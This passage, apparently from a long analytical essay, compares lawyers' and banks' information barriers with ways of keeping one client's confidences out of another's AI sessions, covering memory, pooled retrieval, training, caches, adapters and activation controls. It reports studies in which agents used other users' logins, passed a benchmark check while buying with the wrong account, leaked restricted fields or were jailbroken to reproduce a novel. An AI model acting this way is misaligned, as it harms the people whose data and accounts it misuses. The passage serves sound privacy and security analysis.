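Without being asked to remember anything, ChatGPT stored 67 of the 83 attributes and Claude stored 26. Direct questions recovered an average of 21 percentage points more of the attributes than the assistants' memory pages displayed. Gemini and Copilot displayed none after these conversations, although both had stored about a third or more.

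After the researchers erased all memories and chats from these accounts, the leakage rate on direct questions was 26.7% for ChatGPT, 0.6% for Claude and zero for Gemini, but every assistant still revealed something across the full set of tests. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, explain that one remark can leave copies in raw logs, summaries, search indexes and shared stores, so deleting the visible entry may leave the others in place. *Memorization by Design in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) adds caches to the list.

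The audit tested what each account recalled about its own user, so it doesn't show that Ana's memories reach Ben. Its findings matter more when one account holds several people's affairs. If Dana uses one assistant for all her clients with memory switched on, Ana's minimum price may come up a year later while Dana is working for Cara. Dana couldn't rule this out by reading the memory page or deleting what she saw there. For an account like hers, it would be sensible to presume that confidences passed from one client's work to another's until somebody inspects what the provider stores.

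An assistant can also disclose remembered information in what it writes. In a proof of concept that involved adversarially crafted content, Jarin and colleagues had Gemini send emails to third parties. Gemini disclosed 59 of the 83 attributes at least once, though the users had mentioned none of them in those conversations.

A lawyer comparing two matters looks for facts that would help the new client, but some damaging facts appear only when sessions are combined. Suppose Ana asks in one session how to sell a business before June, and in another how long the wait is at a heart clinic. Neither session says she is selling because she's ill, but an AI that remembers both could infer it. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) tests for this kind of inference with 288 synthetic cases and six memory systems. It finds that what memories reveal together depends more on how they connect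 than on which facts they contain. Deleting either session might protect Ana, but she would have to realize the two were related.

### Pooled retrieval stores

An operator that wants its assistant to learn from experience may put notes from many users in one database. When a user asks a question, software searches the database for entries with a similar meaning and adds the best matches to the text the model reads. Ben's question about what bakeries sell for is very similar in meaning to Ana's note about what she would accept for hers.

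Lin and colleagues describe MemLeak, an experiment in which Mudgal and colleagues traced leaks between synthetic users to this kind of search. The search returned another user's entries from the pooled store because they matched the question. Keeping separate stores or checking who owns each entry could block the leak.

Such a check has to operate at the right level. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested a memory product by looking up records directly by their identifiers. The product returned the record in all 164 look-ups where the caller's user or agent should not have had access. Its code checked which customer organization the request came from but not which user or agent within it was asking. The paper doesn't treat this as a breach in itself, because the test used a key meant to cover the whole organization. But if the bakery app is the memory company's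 customer, Ana and Ben both fall within the same organization, and this check wouldn't keep their records apart. Lum and Zhang (2026), in *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization*, found a related problem while building their own system. When software used an agent's identifier in place of the user's, information crossed between users whose requests ran at the same time.

Confidential information that reaches the model doesn't always do harm. In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with passwords. They pooled 763 past logins from 99 simulated users of shopping, email and payment apps, then gave AI agents tasks for one user at a time. Another user's login was among the top five search results for 84.7% of the apps that the tasks required, but the agents rarely used one. DeepSeek Flash used another user's login in none of 60 runs with one style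 of note and three of 60 with another, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in none of 30.

Misuse became common in a stress test where the memory lacked the user's own login for an app and presented somebody else's as hers. Each of seven models then used the wrong login in at least 28 of 35 runs. The chance of harm is the product of three rates:

P(harm) = P(exposure) × P(use, given exposure) × P(change to the account, given use)

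Every run of the stress test exposed Claude Sonnet 5 to the other person's login. The model used that login in 31 of 35 runs and changed the person's account in 15, so the rate of harm was 43% of all runs. When the memory also held the user's own login, the model misused the other person's in none of 35 runs. Across several models, writing the owner's name in each note cut misuse from 92 to one of 305 paired runs, but much of it returned when the recorded owner was wrong.

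A passing result can hide the problem. In 29 runs, the agent passed the benchmark's official check while using another user's account. In one of those runs, it bought the right earbuds with that user's saved card.

Under *T.C. Theatre*, a court presumes exposure whenever two matters are related and doesn't examine use. Research by So and colleagues shows that this approach would greatly overstate the danger from misplaced passwords. But an agent's use of a password leaves a record, while its use of Ana's minimum price doesn't. If that price appeared in Ben's session and the assistant then told him to offer $400,000, nobody could prove that the assistant wouldn't have suggested the same amount without seeing Ana's price. For a pooled store, a court could therefore check the search logs instead of presuming exposure, but still presume use whenever the logs show that a confidence reached the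 other client's session.

Pooling can also hurt the next client without disclosing anything. Suppose Ana tells the app that "the price" in her sale leaves out the ovens, and the app applies this to the next seller, who then asks for thousands too little. In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested harmless instructions like this on two GPT-4o agents, one that queried hospital records and one that worked in a simulated office chat. For example, one user might say that "last year" meant the past 12 months, and a later user who meant the calendar year would get the wrong count.

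Between 57% and 71% of later tasks failed, depending on the dataset, although all of them had succeeded without the earlier user's instruction. The researchers chose tasks related to the instructions, so the rates don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. On one of the hospital datasets, 98% of the failures were confident wrong answers, which a user would have no reason to question. Rewriting the stored text to remove personal instructions cut the failure rate to 6% in the office chat. It helped less with the hospital records, because the stored computer code still followed the old instructions.

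Operators pool information anyway because it can improve the service. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that shares procedures across users but keeps each user's preferences separate. On simulated delivery, shopping and travel tasks, its average success rate was 1.3 to 2.5 percentage points higher than when each agent learned only from its own user. Letting agents also see other users' preferences lowered the average for all four models tested.

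This is close to the comment's distinction between general practices and specific facts. The loyal arrangement also worked better here. The distinction would be hard to maintain for bakeries in a small town. A procedure based on 500 sales is expertise, but the next buyer can learn how Ana negotiates if the procedure is based on a single sale.

### Training on conversations

Inspection helps least when information carries over through training, because a model trained on Ana's chat contains no file marked "Ana" to look for. In late 2025, OpenAI trained on consumer chats unless users opted out, and Anthropic asked its consumer users to choose whether their chats could be used. Both companies excluded business customers' data from training by default.

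Models can reproduce text they trained on. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026), Ahmed and colleagues recovered about 96% of the first Harry Potter novel, nearly word for word, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards. They got only 4% from GPT-4.1 before it refused to continue. But earlier research found that models memorize text more often when it is repeated. A famous novel appears in training data many times, in full and in quotations, while Ana typed her minimum price once or twice.

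The risk isn't zero. In 2021, Carlini and colleagues got an older model to reproduce names and phone numbers that appeared in only one document in its training data. But if Ben asked a model for Ana's minimum and it answered $400,000, he couldn't easily tell whether it had memorized the number or made it up. The bakery would also probably have sold by the time a new model came out, although some secrets stay sensitive for much longer.

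Removing confidential information from a model after training is unreliable. Unlearning methods adjust a model's weights so that it stops producing certain information, without retraining it from scratch. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhang and colleagues tested methods that also try to preserve a model's other abilities. The models retained 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose. After compression to four bits per weight, a common way to make models cheaper to run, that rose to 83%. The methods had apparently suppressed the information without erasing it. Jarin and colleagues quote draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, which warned that erasing someone's data may be impossible without retraining or deleting the model.

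Playbook knowledge is more likely to carry over. Just as RealPage's models could learn from old leases how tenants respond to rent increases, a model trained on many sellers' conversations could learn that people who mention a lease deadline usually accept the next offer. Rule 1.9 would treat this as a lawyer's ordinary experience, as it would if Dana had handled those sales. But Dana's experience helps only her own clients, while every buyer who uses the model could benefit from what sellers told it.

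Neither the provider nor Ana can reliably show whether the model's weights contain a particular confidence. Extracting it proves that they do, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that they don't. The best evidence that they don't is a record showing that her chat never entered the training data. Without that record, Weinfeld's reasoning still applies, although a presumption that barred the model from serving anyone opposed to any past user would leave it with almost no clients.

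### What bar associations have told lawyers

The ABA addressed this problem in Formal Opinion 512 (2024), which concerns lawyers who use generative AI. The ABA is especially wary of "self-learning" tools, which learn from what users enter. According to The Bar Examiner's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools*, the ABA sees a risk that such a tool will improperly disclose one client's information even if only lawyers at the same firm use it. Eli might get a suggestion based on Ana's file without knowing where it came from. JD Supra's *American Bar Association Issues Formal Opinion on Use of Generative AI Tools* notes that this could breach an ethical wall inside the firm, or let other lawyers use a client's data to benefit other clients.

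The ABA opinion therefore requires a client's informed consent before a lawyer enters information about the representation into a self-learning tool. Business Law Today's *ABA Ethics Opinion on Generative AI Offers Useful Framework* reports that a standard paragraph in the engagement letter isn't enough. Mondaq's *ABA Weighs In on Generative AI Use in Legal Practice* notes that ABA opinions are persuasive but don't bind state bars or courts. It also quotes the ABA committee's concession that the risks may change in ways that would alter its conclusion.

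Two months earlier, the Pennsylvania and Philadelphia bar associations had warned in Joint Formal Opinion 2024-200 that some generative AI systems lack the ethical walls that law offices use, and could break the conflict-of-interest rules (Rules 1.7 and 1.9) by using information from one representation to inform another. In Formal Opinion 2025-205, the Oregon State Bar distinguishes "open" tools, which may share or train on what lawyers enter, from "closed" ones, and expects lawyers to get client consent before entering confidential information into an open tool.

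"Self-learning" is too broad a category for deciding when to ask for consent. It could mean a pooled store, where Eli could see a sentence from Ana's file the same afternoon, or a training run that might leave only a faint statistical trace of that sentence months later. A vendor could also promise never to train on client data while its tool still searches a store that the whole firm shares. Dana would need to ask the vendor about each channel before she could explain the risk to Ana.

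These opinions also govern only what Ana's lawyer does with her information. Dana must explain the risks and get Ana's agreement before entering the $400,000 figure into a self-learning tool. If Ana types the same figure into a consumer chatbot herself, no lawyer is there to explain the risks, and the provider may rely on a setting she accepted when she signed up.

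## What the law accepts as an information barrier

Even if Dana keeps Ana's figures out of an AI tool, she still remembers them, and she may move to a firm where somebody is working for Ben. The law sometimes allows such a move if the new firm sets up an information barrier, which lawyers usually call a screen.

Suppose the bakery sale closes in March and Dana changes firms in June. In September Ben asks Iris, one of Dana's new colleagues, to sue Ana over the broken oven. Dana can't take the case, because it is substantially related to the sale, and imputation would normally stop Iris too. Under the ABA's *Rule 1.10*, Iris can represent Ben without Ana's consent if the firm does all of the following:

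- screens Dana in time
- keeps her out of Ben's case completely
- gives her no part of the fee from it
- promptly sends Ana a written notice that describes the screen, states that Dana and the firm are complying with the rules, mentions that a tribunal may be able to review the arrangement, and promises to answer her questions and objections
- has Dana and a partner certify their compliance, at reasonable intervals if Ana asks in writing, and again when the screen ends.

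Rule 1.0(k) defines screening as isolating a lawyer from any participation in a matter through timely procedures that are reasonably adequate to protect the information. In practice, Dana wouldn't discuss the oven with Iris, and the firm would lock her out of Ben's file.

Despite the ban on sharing the fee, a comment in the Texas Disciplinary Rules of Professional Conduct's *1.10 Imputation of Conflicts of Interest* lets a screened lawyer receive a salary or partnership share that was agreed independently beforehand. If Ben's case earns the firm $100,000 in profit and Dana is entitled to 1% of all profits, she makes $1,000 from it. That gives her a small reason to help Iris, though much less than 20% of the fee would.

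Ana also has to take the firm's word for most of this, since the certifications come from Dana and her partner.

### Why the exception is for newcomers

The exception covers only conflicts that a lawyer brings from a previous firm and that come from the rule on former clients. It wouldn't have let Eli represent Ben while Ana was his own firm's client, because a screen protects secrets but not loyalty.

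A firm also can't use this kind of screen to sue its own former client. The drafters of California's Rule 1.10 called this limit appropriate and compared it with the rules for government lawyers and judges' staff, who can be screened only when they move to new jobs. A newcomer is one person, and her old files normally stay behind, so the new firm can separate her from the case before she says anything about it. But at the old firm, Ana's figures may already be in shared files, and colleagues who talked with Dana during the sale may remember them.

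Screening also makes it easier for lawyers to change jobs. New Hampshire's drafters explained their rule as a compromise among lawyers who want to move, clients of the new firm who want to keep their lawyers, and former clients who want their secrets kept.

### New Hampshire and California

States disagree about whether a lawyer who knows a lot about a case can be safely screened. In about 2016, California's drafters counted 18 jurisdictions that allowed screening even for lawyers who had been heavily involved in the earlier matter, and 14 that allowed it only in limited circumstances, such as when the lawyer had played a small part. Texas was on neither list but now allows screening.

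New Hampshire's Rule 1.10 doesn't require Ana's consent, but calls for more evidence than the ABA's rule does. Dana must give Ana an affidavit swearing that she won't participate in the case or discuss it with anyone at the firm. A partner must describe how the screen works and swear that everyone at the firm knows about it. If Ana challenges the screen, the firm must show that it complied. The firm can't use a screen if the matter is still going on when Dana moves and she was substantially involved in it or received substantial material information about it.

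California is stricter about finished matters. It doesn't allow a screen if the lawyer substantially participated in the same matter or a substantially related one, even if that matter ended before she changed firms. Whether her participation was substantial depends on factors such as her level of responsibility, the time she spent on the matter, and her contact with the client. Dana clearly couldn't be screened, because she ran the sale.

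The table shows whether Dana's new firm could represent Ben without Ana's consent, in the original example and in one where Dana switches firms during the lawsuit.

| Rule | Dana handled the sale and moved before the lawsuit | Dana was defending Ana in the lawsuit when she moved |
|---|---|---|
| ABA model and Texas | Yes, with a screen | Yes, with a screen |
| New Hampshire | Yes, with a screen and affidavits | No |
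| California | No | No |

Even where the rule allows a screen, a court may remove the firm from a case. According to the Texas comments, judges can consider other factors when the opposing side asks them to disqualify the firm.

### Why KPMG's barrier failed

The ABA's definition requires reasonable procedures, while English law requires the barrier to work. The leading English case is Prince Jefri's dispute with KPMG, which the House of Lords decided in 1998.

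KPMG had audited the Brunei Investment Agency, which manages the government's money, since 1983. From 1996 to 1998 its forensic accountants also helped the prince, the agency's longtime chairman, with a major lawsuit. They learned what he owned, where it was, and which companies held it for him. That work, which earned KPMG about £4.6 million, had ended by mid-May 1998, and in July KPMG agreed to trace money for the agency. It decided there was no conflict because the prince was no longer a client, and it didn't tell him about the new work or ask for his consent.

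KPMG set up a fairly elaborate barrier. Staff could join the new project only after confirming that they had no confidential information about the prince. Most of them worked in Brunei, and the rest used a restricted room in a different building from the forensic department. The project had its own file servers. KPMG deleted the prince's electronic files from its computers, and its solicitors kept the paper files. About 50 people worked on the project, including 11 who had done some work for the prince, though KPMG said that none of the 11 had learned anything confidential. The solicitors contacted 146 people who had worked for him, who confirmed that they hadn't discussed confidential matters outside the team. Another 23 had left KPMG and couldn't be found.

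According to Accountancy Age's *Online Extra*, the trial judge, Pumfrey, thought KPMG had taken every step one would expect, but that informal conversations were bound to happen. He ordered KPMG to stop. The Court of Appeal disagreed, and the prince appealed to the House of Lords.

Under the old test, a court would step in only if there was a significant risk of disclosure or misuse. As O'Hanlon (1999), in *Tuesday Law Report*, explains, Lord Millett thought this exposed the former client to an avoidable risk that he had never agreed to. The new test has two steps:

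1. The former client shows that the firm has his confidential information, and that it may be relevant to work for someone whose interests are or may be adverse to his. This is often easy to show.
2. The firm then has to show that there is no risk of the information reaching the people working for the other client. The risk must be real, not fanciful, but according to *Conflicts of Duty with former Client* it "need not be substantial."

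The second step puts the burden on the firm because, in Lord Millett's view, information moves within a firm unless someone takes special measures to stop it. He adapted a Canadian test that required "all reasonable" measures, replacing those words with "effective." Lord Hope added that a client may never be able to prove afterwards how a secret got out, who passed it on, or what harm it did. The firm, by contrast, can choose whether to take the new work.

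KPMG didn't meet this test. The judges described it as very experienced with information barriers, according to CMS Law-Now's *House of Lords rule on the inadequacy of Chinese Walls* (1999), but it had set up this one for a single project, between people in the same department. Both projects used large, changing teams, so people who had worked for the prince could return to other jobs alongside colleagues who were investigating him. Lord Millett said a barrier should be an established part of the firm's structure and shouldn't depend on staff swearing afterwards that they had kept quiet. Accountancy Age's *Big Five* (1999) reported that the judgment called for physically separating departments, even in the dining areas, and that experts privately thought this almost impossible within a forensic department.

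The court let KPMG go on auditing the agency. The heavy burden on firms also has limits. According to Legal Futures' *Court of Appeal upholds law firm's Chinese wall*, a later court refused to apply it to a law firm that had previously acted against the complaining company, which had never been the firm's client.

### A barrier built after the problem appeared

Three months after the House of Lords gave its reasons, the England and Wales High Court had to decide in *Young and Irby v. Rhodes and Attwood* (1999) whether a barrier set up for a particular conflict could ever be good enough. A group of 659 investors in a Lloyd's insurance syndicate was suing the syndicate's auditors, PKF, and had hired Frank Attwood, an accountant at Robson Rhodes, to help. After discussing the weaknesses of their case and their tactics with them for more than a year, Attwood phoned to say that his firm planned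 to merge with PKF.

The investors asked the judge, Laddie, to block the merger until after the trial, relying on Lord Millett's remark about established barriers. Laddie thought the remark meant only that a permanent barrier is more likely to work than an improvised one. If a barrier works, he said, it doesn't matter when the firm built it. The barrier in this case was also easier to build than KPMG's, because only a handful of people knew the confidential information.

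He still thought the firms' promises were inadequate, and he refused to make the investors describe exactly how a leak might happen, since nobody can predict every mistake. He allowed the merger on condition that Attwood and two colleagues worked in different premises from anyone at PKF connected with the dispute and had no professional contact with them, though they could meet at the Christmas party. The investors could also send an independent expert to check that Robson Rhodes had deleted their files from its computers.

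The barrier protected the investors' secrets, but they still lost their adviser. Robson Rhodes had promised to help them through to the trial and now refused. Laddie decided not to order the firm to continue, because the investors could never be sure that Attwood would attack his future partners as hard as the case required, so they could only claim damages.

### Standing barriers at banks

Investment banks have the kind of permanent barrier that Lord Millett preferred. A bank may advise a company on a secret takeover while traders in another department buy and sell that company's shares. It may also advise the company's rivals. Section 15(g) of the Securities Exchange Act requires brokers and dealers to establish, maintain and enforce written policies reasonably designed to prevent the misuse of important nonpublic information. It doesn't require them to get each client's consent before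 serving a competitor.

The rule for banks mainly protects people who trade in the market, while the rule for lawyers protects the client. This is partly why a bank can do so much behind a barrier that a law firm can't. A bank's barrier typically involves separate entrances, soundproof walls, and systems that monitor and record employees' communications (Lee, Nathan and Wang, *China Walls*, 2024). The SEC can fine a bank for a weak barrier even without evidence that anyone misused information, whereas a law firm's former client usually has to discover the conflict and then complain.

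European law similarly lets a bank trade a company's shares while the bank's lending department holds inside information about that company, as long as effective barriers keep the information from the traders.

### Whether the barriers hold

Most of the older evidence suggests that the barriers leaked. Lee and colleagues list eight papers that found breaches, including Seyhun (2008) and Ivashina and Sun (2011), and one that found none between trading desks and investment banks in the same group (Griffin, Shu and Topaloglu, 2012). None of these papers has data from after 2013, and regulators have tightened the rules since the 2008 financial crisis.

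Newer and more detailed evidence comes from Germany. In *Know Your Customer*, Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber (2026) combined the central bank's loan records with every trade by banks that hold a German license. They studied about 168 million trades made around the time of 39,994 corporate events, such as profit warnings and mergers. They tested whether banks traded better in the shares of companies for which they were the largest lender or provided at least 25% of the loans.

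Before unscheduled good news, lending banks bought more of the borrower's shares than other banks did, and before bad news they sold more. They started up to four weeks early and reversed the trades afterwards. A bank trading at random would trade in the right direction both before and after an event 25% of the time, and the average for all banks was 25.7%. A lending relationship raised the probability of getting both trades right by 6.2 percentage points for unscheduled events that moved the share price by more than 2%. Even lending banks usually failed to get both right, but their advantage was still worth about €400,000 per borrower each quarter. With 11 such borrowers, the average in the study, a bank would make about €4.4 million a quarter.

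Haselmann and colleagues tested whether the banks' trading advantage came from their borrowers or from expertise, since a bank that lends to a carmaker probably understands carmakers and could trade their shares well without any leak. First, they looked at trading before and after the lending relationship. The advantage disappeared when the loan ended, although expertise should have lasted. Second, they looked at events, such as joint ventures, that involved a borrower and another company with no loan from the bank. The bank was about 20 percentage points more likely to trade the other company's shares in the right direction around these events, but showed no such skill around that company's other news. Both results suggest that the information came from the borrower, though the researchers could observe only the trades, not the conversations.

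The information may have passed from lenders to traders without a conversation. Banking rules require a central risk department that sees both the loans and the trades. Suppose the traders have bet €50 million that a borrower's shares will fall, and the lending department learns that someone is about to buy the company at a high price. The risk department can't tell the traders this, but if it suddenly cuts their limit to €10 million, they can guess why. Haselmann and colleagues found evidence consistent with leaks through this department. Even if lenders and traders never communicate, the barrier between them could fail because the people above it give instructions to both sides.

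Lee and colleagues reached a much more favorable conclusion about a different kind of barrier. They studied 20 million trades involving the Israeli shekel from January 2019 to March 2024 to see whether currency dealers shared information with investment funds owned by the same banking group. An unusually large trade suggests that a firm has learned something valuable. If the firm shared that information with another firm, the second firm should trade more than unrelated firms on the same day. The table shows this increase in units of standard deviation, a measure of how much a firm's daily trading normally varies.

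| Firm making the large trade | Firm that might learn from it | Increase in its trading |
|---|---|---|
| Dealer | Fund in the same group, behind a barrier | None detected |
| Dealer | Unrelated group's fund that often trades with the dealer | 0.76 |
| Fund | Fund in the same group, no barrier | 1.80, or 3.15 if the two funds use the same dealers |

The last two rows check the method. They suggest that it can detect shared information, and that firms in the same group share a lot when nothing stops them. The result for walled-off funds is less precise than "none detected" suggests, because the data are consistent with an increase of up to 0.53. The test in the other direction, from funds to dealers, rules out an increase above 0.082, compared with an increase of 0.182 for dealers that regularly trade with the fund.

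The second row would worry a client because the dealers apparently kept information from their own group's funds while sharing it with other customers. A barrier around one department doesn't stop its staff from talking to people outside the firm.

Lee and colleagues suggest that their results may differ from those of the German study because an earlier version of that study covered 2012 to 2017, when American banks were still adapting to new rules. The barriers also served different purposes. In Germany, the secrets were about particular companies, and the traders were investing the bank's own money. In the shekel market, the valuable information was mostly about currency trades and would lose its value within days. It's therefore quite possible that barriers work between dealers and funds but leak between lenders and traders.

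### Four criteria for any barrier

These rules and studies suggest four criteria for judging a barrier, whoever or whatever it separates:

1. Separation before exposure. The barrier has to be in place before anyone working for the second client could receive the first client's information. It also has to cover supervisors and shared departments, since an instruction from someone who knows both sides can give a secret away.
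2. Proof. Whoever runs the barrier should have to show that it works, preferably with records that an outsider can check. Sworn statements are weaker evidence, because people don't always notice what they have let slip.
3. Notice. The first client should hear about the barrier early enough to object. Ana may know that Dana's assistant still works for both firms, which Iris's partners might never discover by themselves.
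4. No reward for breach. Nobody who could pass on the information should earn more by doing so. A firm can withhold a fee from one lawyer, but it's much harder to stop a whole bank from profiting when its traders do well.

The fourth criterion affects how much proof a client should want. If Dana would gain at most $1,000 from Ben's case, affidavits and a locked file may be enough for Ana. But if a breach would earn the firm millions every quarter, Ana should want an outsider to inspect the records.

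## Building information barriers into a shared AI system

A law firm's information barrier has to account for people who can't forget what they've read. Software doesn't have that problem in the same form, and computer scientists have been building barriers into it for decades. In 1989, Brewer and Nash's *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* turned the barriers that financial firms use into rules a computer can enforce.

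### The Brewer-Nash rules

The model arranges information in three levels. The lowest level is single files. All the files about one company form that company's dataset, and the datasets of competing companies form a conflict class. The computer also records everything each person has read.

Under the read rule, a person may open a file only if, for each file they have already read, the new file is in the same dataset or a different conflict class. A new employee has read nothing and can start with any client, but reading that client's files rules out the other clients in the same conflict class.

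In the bakery sale, the datasets of Ana, Ben and Cara would make up one conflict class. Suppose the same service also has a client called Jonas, a dentist, who is in a class of his own. An adviser's day might go like this:

1. She opens Ana's file. The computer allows it because she hasn't read anything yet.
2. She asks for Ben's file. The computer refuses, because it is a different dataset in the same class as Ana's.
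3. She asks for Jonas's file and gets it.
4. She tries to save a note in Ana's file. The computer refuses, although it would have let her do so before step 3.

The write rule causes the last refusal. She may write to a dataset only if the read rule would let her open it and if she has no access to unsanitized information (information that could still be traced to a particular client) in any other dataset. This prevents leaks through a third client. If she copied Ana's $400,000 minimum into Jonas's file, a second adviser who worked for Ben and Jonas would find it there.

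An adviser who has read the unsanitized files of any two clients therefore can't add anything, including advice, to either client's files, even if the clients are unrelated. The same is true if she has somehow read the files of two rivals, such as Ben and Cara.

This would make ordinary work almost impossible, since most advisers have more than one client. *On the Chinese Wall Model* (Kessler, 1992) calls the write permission very restricted and proposes letting the list of conflicts change as information moves. In the example, the adviser could presumably write in Jonas's file, but that file would then conflict with Ben's, so Ben's adviser could no longer open it.

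In the year the Brewer-Nash model appeared, T. Y. Lin objected that conflict isn't transitive. *Brewer-Nash Scrutinised* (Capozucca, Horne and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an author who has a conflict with each of two readers, though the readers may have none with each other. Suppose Ana is negotiating a price with Ben and a lease with her landlord. Ana's dataset can belong to only one conflict class, so Ben and the landlord must both join it, and an adviser who has read Ben's file can't help the landlord with anything. If the landlord is also in a dispute with a plumber, the plumber joins too, and the class keeps growing as its members' other disputes are added.

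Lin's solution was to list the pairs of clients who conflict, and Capozucca and colleagues say this idea is now mainstream. They also tightened some of the original definitions and used software to check proofs of all the theorems. The rules confine information as intended, provided somebody has labeled the files and conflicts correctly.

The model also gives every file a single owner. A draft contract between Ana and Ben belongs to both of them, so a real system would need a rule for shared documents.

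### Weights that have read everyone's files

Suppose a provider trains a model on its clients' conversations, and we apply these rules to the training run as if it were a reader. The read rule would stop the run when it moved from Ana's conversations to Ben's. A run that used only Ana's and Jonas's conversations would satisfy the read rule, but the resulting model could not reply to either client without breaking the write rule. Interpreted strictly, the rules bar a model trained on any two clients' confidential information from advising either one.

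The only way around this is to treat the weights as sanitized. Brewer and Nash let everyone read sanitized information, which is disguised so that nobody can trace it to a client. They note that this works only if there is enough data to prevent people from inferring the source, and they assume without proof that it's possible. RealPage's 12-month limit on training data is a legal version of the same idea. Since testing can't show that the weights contain no trace of a particular secret, it is safer to leave confidential conversations out of training.

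### Separate sessions

If the provider does that, each session can count as a new reader with access to one client's dataset. Brewer and Nash proved that a firm needs at least as many advisers as there are datasets in its largest conflict class, so the bakery sale needs three. An AI service can open three sessions in a second, whereas a law firm might struggle to find three lawyers who have never discussed the case.

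Brewer and Nash would probably have objected to treating two sessions of one model as separate readers. They insisted that a reader is a human user, not a user together with a program, because otherwise an analyst could read two rivals' files by opening them in different programs. Two sessions of one model look a lot like one analyst using two programs. But the analyst is a problem because she remembers both files after closing the programs, whereas a session without persistent memory passes nothing on to the next.

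Their objection still applies when something connects the sessions. If Dana opens one session for Ana and another for Ben, she is in the analyst's position, and so is an agent that keeps notes from one task to the next. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, describe an agent that serves a research group in separate sessions but records useful methods in a common "playbook." The playbook includes one scientist's preferred settings for crystal experiments. When a colleague asks what the group is doing, the agent summarizes the playbook and reveals the first scientist's unpublished work.

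### Caches

Even without a common memory, sessions usually run on the same servers, which save intermediate calculations in a key-value cache. When a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one, the server can reuse the saved calculations and start its reply sooner. If clients share the cache, one client may be able to infer something about what another recently typed from how quickly a reply starts. Separate sessions don't prevent this, because the information leaks through the reply's timing, not its text.

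The provider can stop timing leaks through a shared cache by giving each client a separate one, but this means repeating calculations. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, found that separate caches made users wait 2.3% to 8.9% longer for a reply to begin with a model of 13 billion weights, and 8.3% to 38.9% longer with one of 70 billion. Their system treats all text as private until a background check finds nothing sensitive in it, then lets other clients' requests reuse it. This cut the extra delay by up to 41%. But the check could miss a confidential figure such as "$400,000", which looks much less sensitive than a bank account number. To limit the damage from mistakes, a monitor makes text private again if the pattern of reuse looks suspicious.

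A simpler approach divides the cache according to where the text came from. The operator's instructions to the bakery app come before Ana's and Ben's own messages and are the same for both clients, so sharing the calculations for that text reveals nothing about either. In *Governing the KV Cache*, Addagada (2026) proposes mixing a secret code for each client into the cache's labels from the point where the clients' texts diverge, so that no other client's request can match. On one test machine, a reply to a long prompt took 149.6 milliseconds to begin without a cache and 32.8 with a fully shared one. The defense has run only in simulation, but Addagada estimates that a reply would begin in 41.2 milliseconds, which keeps about 93% of the benefit. That prompt was 94% common to all clients, and the benefit shrinks when clients share less text.

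Secret labels work only for caches that match identical text. Some services reuse a whole answer when a new question is similar in meaning to an old one. Ana's and Ben's questions about the bakery would be similar even with different labels, so the operator has to give each client a separate search index.

### Checking permissions before the model reads

When an assistant searches stored files, the most useful barrier for a service like the bakery app is probably a permission check on the results before they reach the model. Ordinary software compares each file's owner with the person asking and passes on only what that person may see. If Ana's file never enters Ben's session, Ben can't extract it from the model, however he words his questions.

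Checking permissions after the model has received the data is much harder. In an experiment with medical records, *PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave two small models files that included fields the user had no right to see. With no instructions about permissions, the models disclosed restricted information in about 97% of tests, because they are trained to answer questions from the text they are given.

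The check depends on correct labels. If someone files Ana's repair invoice under Ben's name, the software will deliver it to Ben.

A system also needs a policy for files it can't identify. It can "fail open," by granting access and recording it for someone to review, or "fail closed," by leaving the file out. Failing closed sometimes makes the assistant's work less complete, but it is usually better for Ana because she can supply a missing invoice later but can't undo a disclosure.

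### An adapter for each client

Permission checks at retrieval don't protect clients' files if an operator has trained the model on them. For example, a company might train one model on every department's files so that it can answer questions without searching them each time. Anyone who can question the model may then be able to get information from any department's files.

Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025), in *Permissioned LLMs*, build information barriers with adapters, small sets of additional weights that sit on top of an unchanged base model. They train each adapter on one security domain, a group of files that require the same permission. When someone asks a question, the system looks up that person's permissions and switches on only the matching adapter. For people with access to several domains, it can activate several adapters, merge them, or use one trained on the combined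 files.

They count the system as correct if each answer uses only the adapters that the person has permission for, plus the base model that everyone shares. To test this in practice, they measure the "access advantage," which is roughly

average score with the right permission − average score with the wrong one

for questions about a given domain. If a model answers 80% of questions about Ana's business correctly with her adapter and 30% with Ben's, the advantage is 50 points. The remaining 30% isn't necessarily a leak, since the base model may know enough about bakeries to answer some questions anyway. But a large advantage doesn't prove that there's no leak either.

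Separate adapters can also make the model less capable, perhaps because each learns from less data. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Authorization*, compared models built this way with models trained in the ordinary way on all the data at once. Accuracy on two knowledge tests was 2.5 to 12.3 percentage points lower with separate training. A firm with ten domains would also have to train 1,023 adapters to have a specially trained one for every combination, though it could avoid this by merging adapters.

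The system also needs a way to choose which adapter to switch on. In Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026), *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing*, a secret key unlocks the adapter that can reveal private data, and requests without a valid key go to one that hides it. The routing picked the right adapter every time in their tests. But anyone who steals a valid key has the owner's access until the operator replaces the key, and the routing can't detect misuse by an authorized employee.

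For Ana, adapters mostly solve a problem that the app could avoid by not training on her conversations. They would be more useful to a company with a few dozen departments than to a consumer service with millions of clients.

### Controls on activations

Sometimes the model has to read a file that the user is allowed to see only part of. A receptionist might need a patient's appointment times from a record that also contains a diagnosis. The barrier then has to work while the model is writing its response.

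As a model processes text, it produces long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. Sun and colleagues gave a model the same question with different permissions and compared the activations. The differences were surprisingly simple, with 13 of 3,584 directions accounting for 80% of the variation in one model. They then trained a small adjustment along such directions for each level of permission. The system applies the matching adjustment as the model writes, without changing the model's weights.

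This table shows how often the models disclosed restricted information. The last column covers prompts in which the user tried to get around the limits, for example by claiming to be an administrator.

| How the system set the limits | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B, hostile prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
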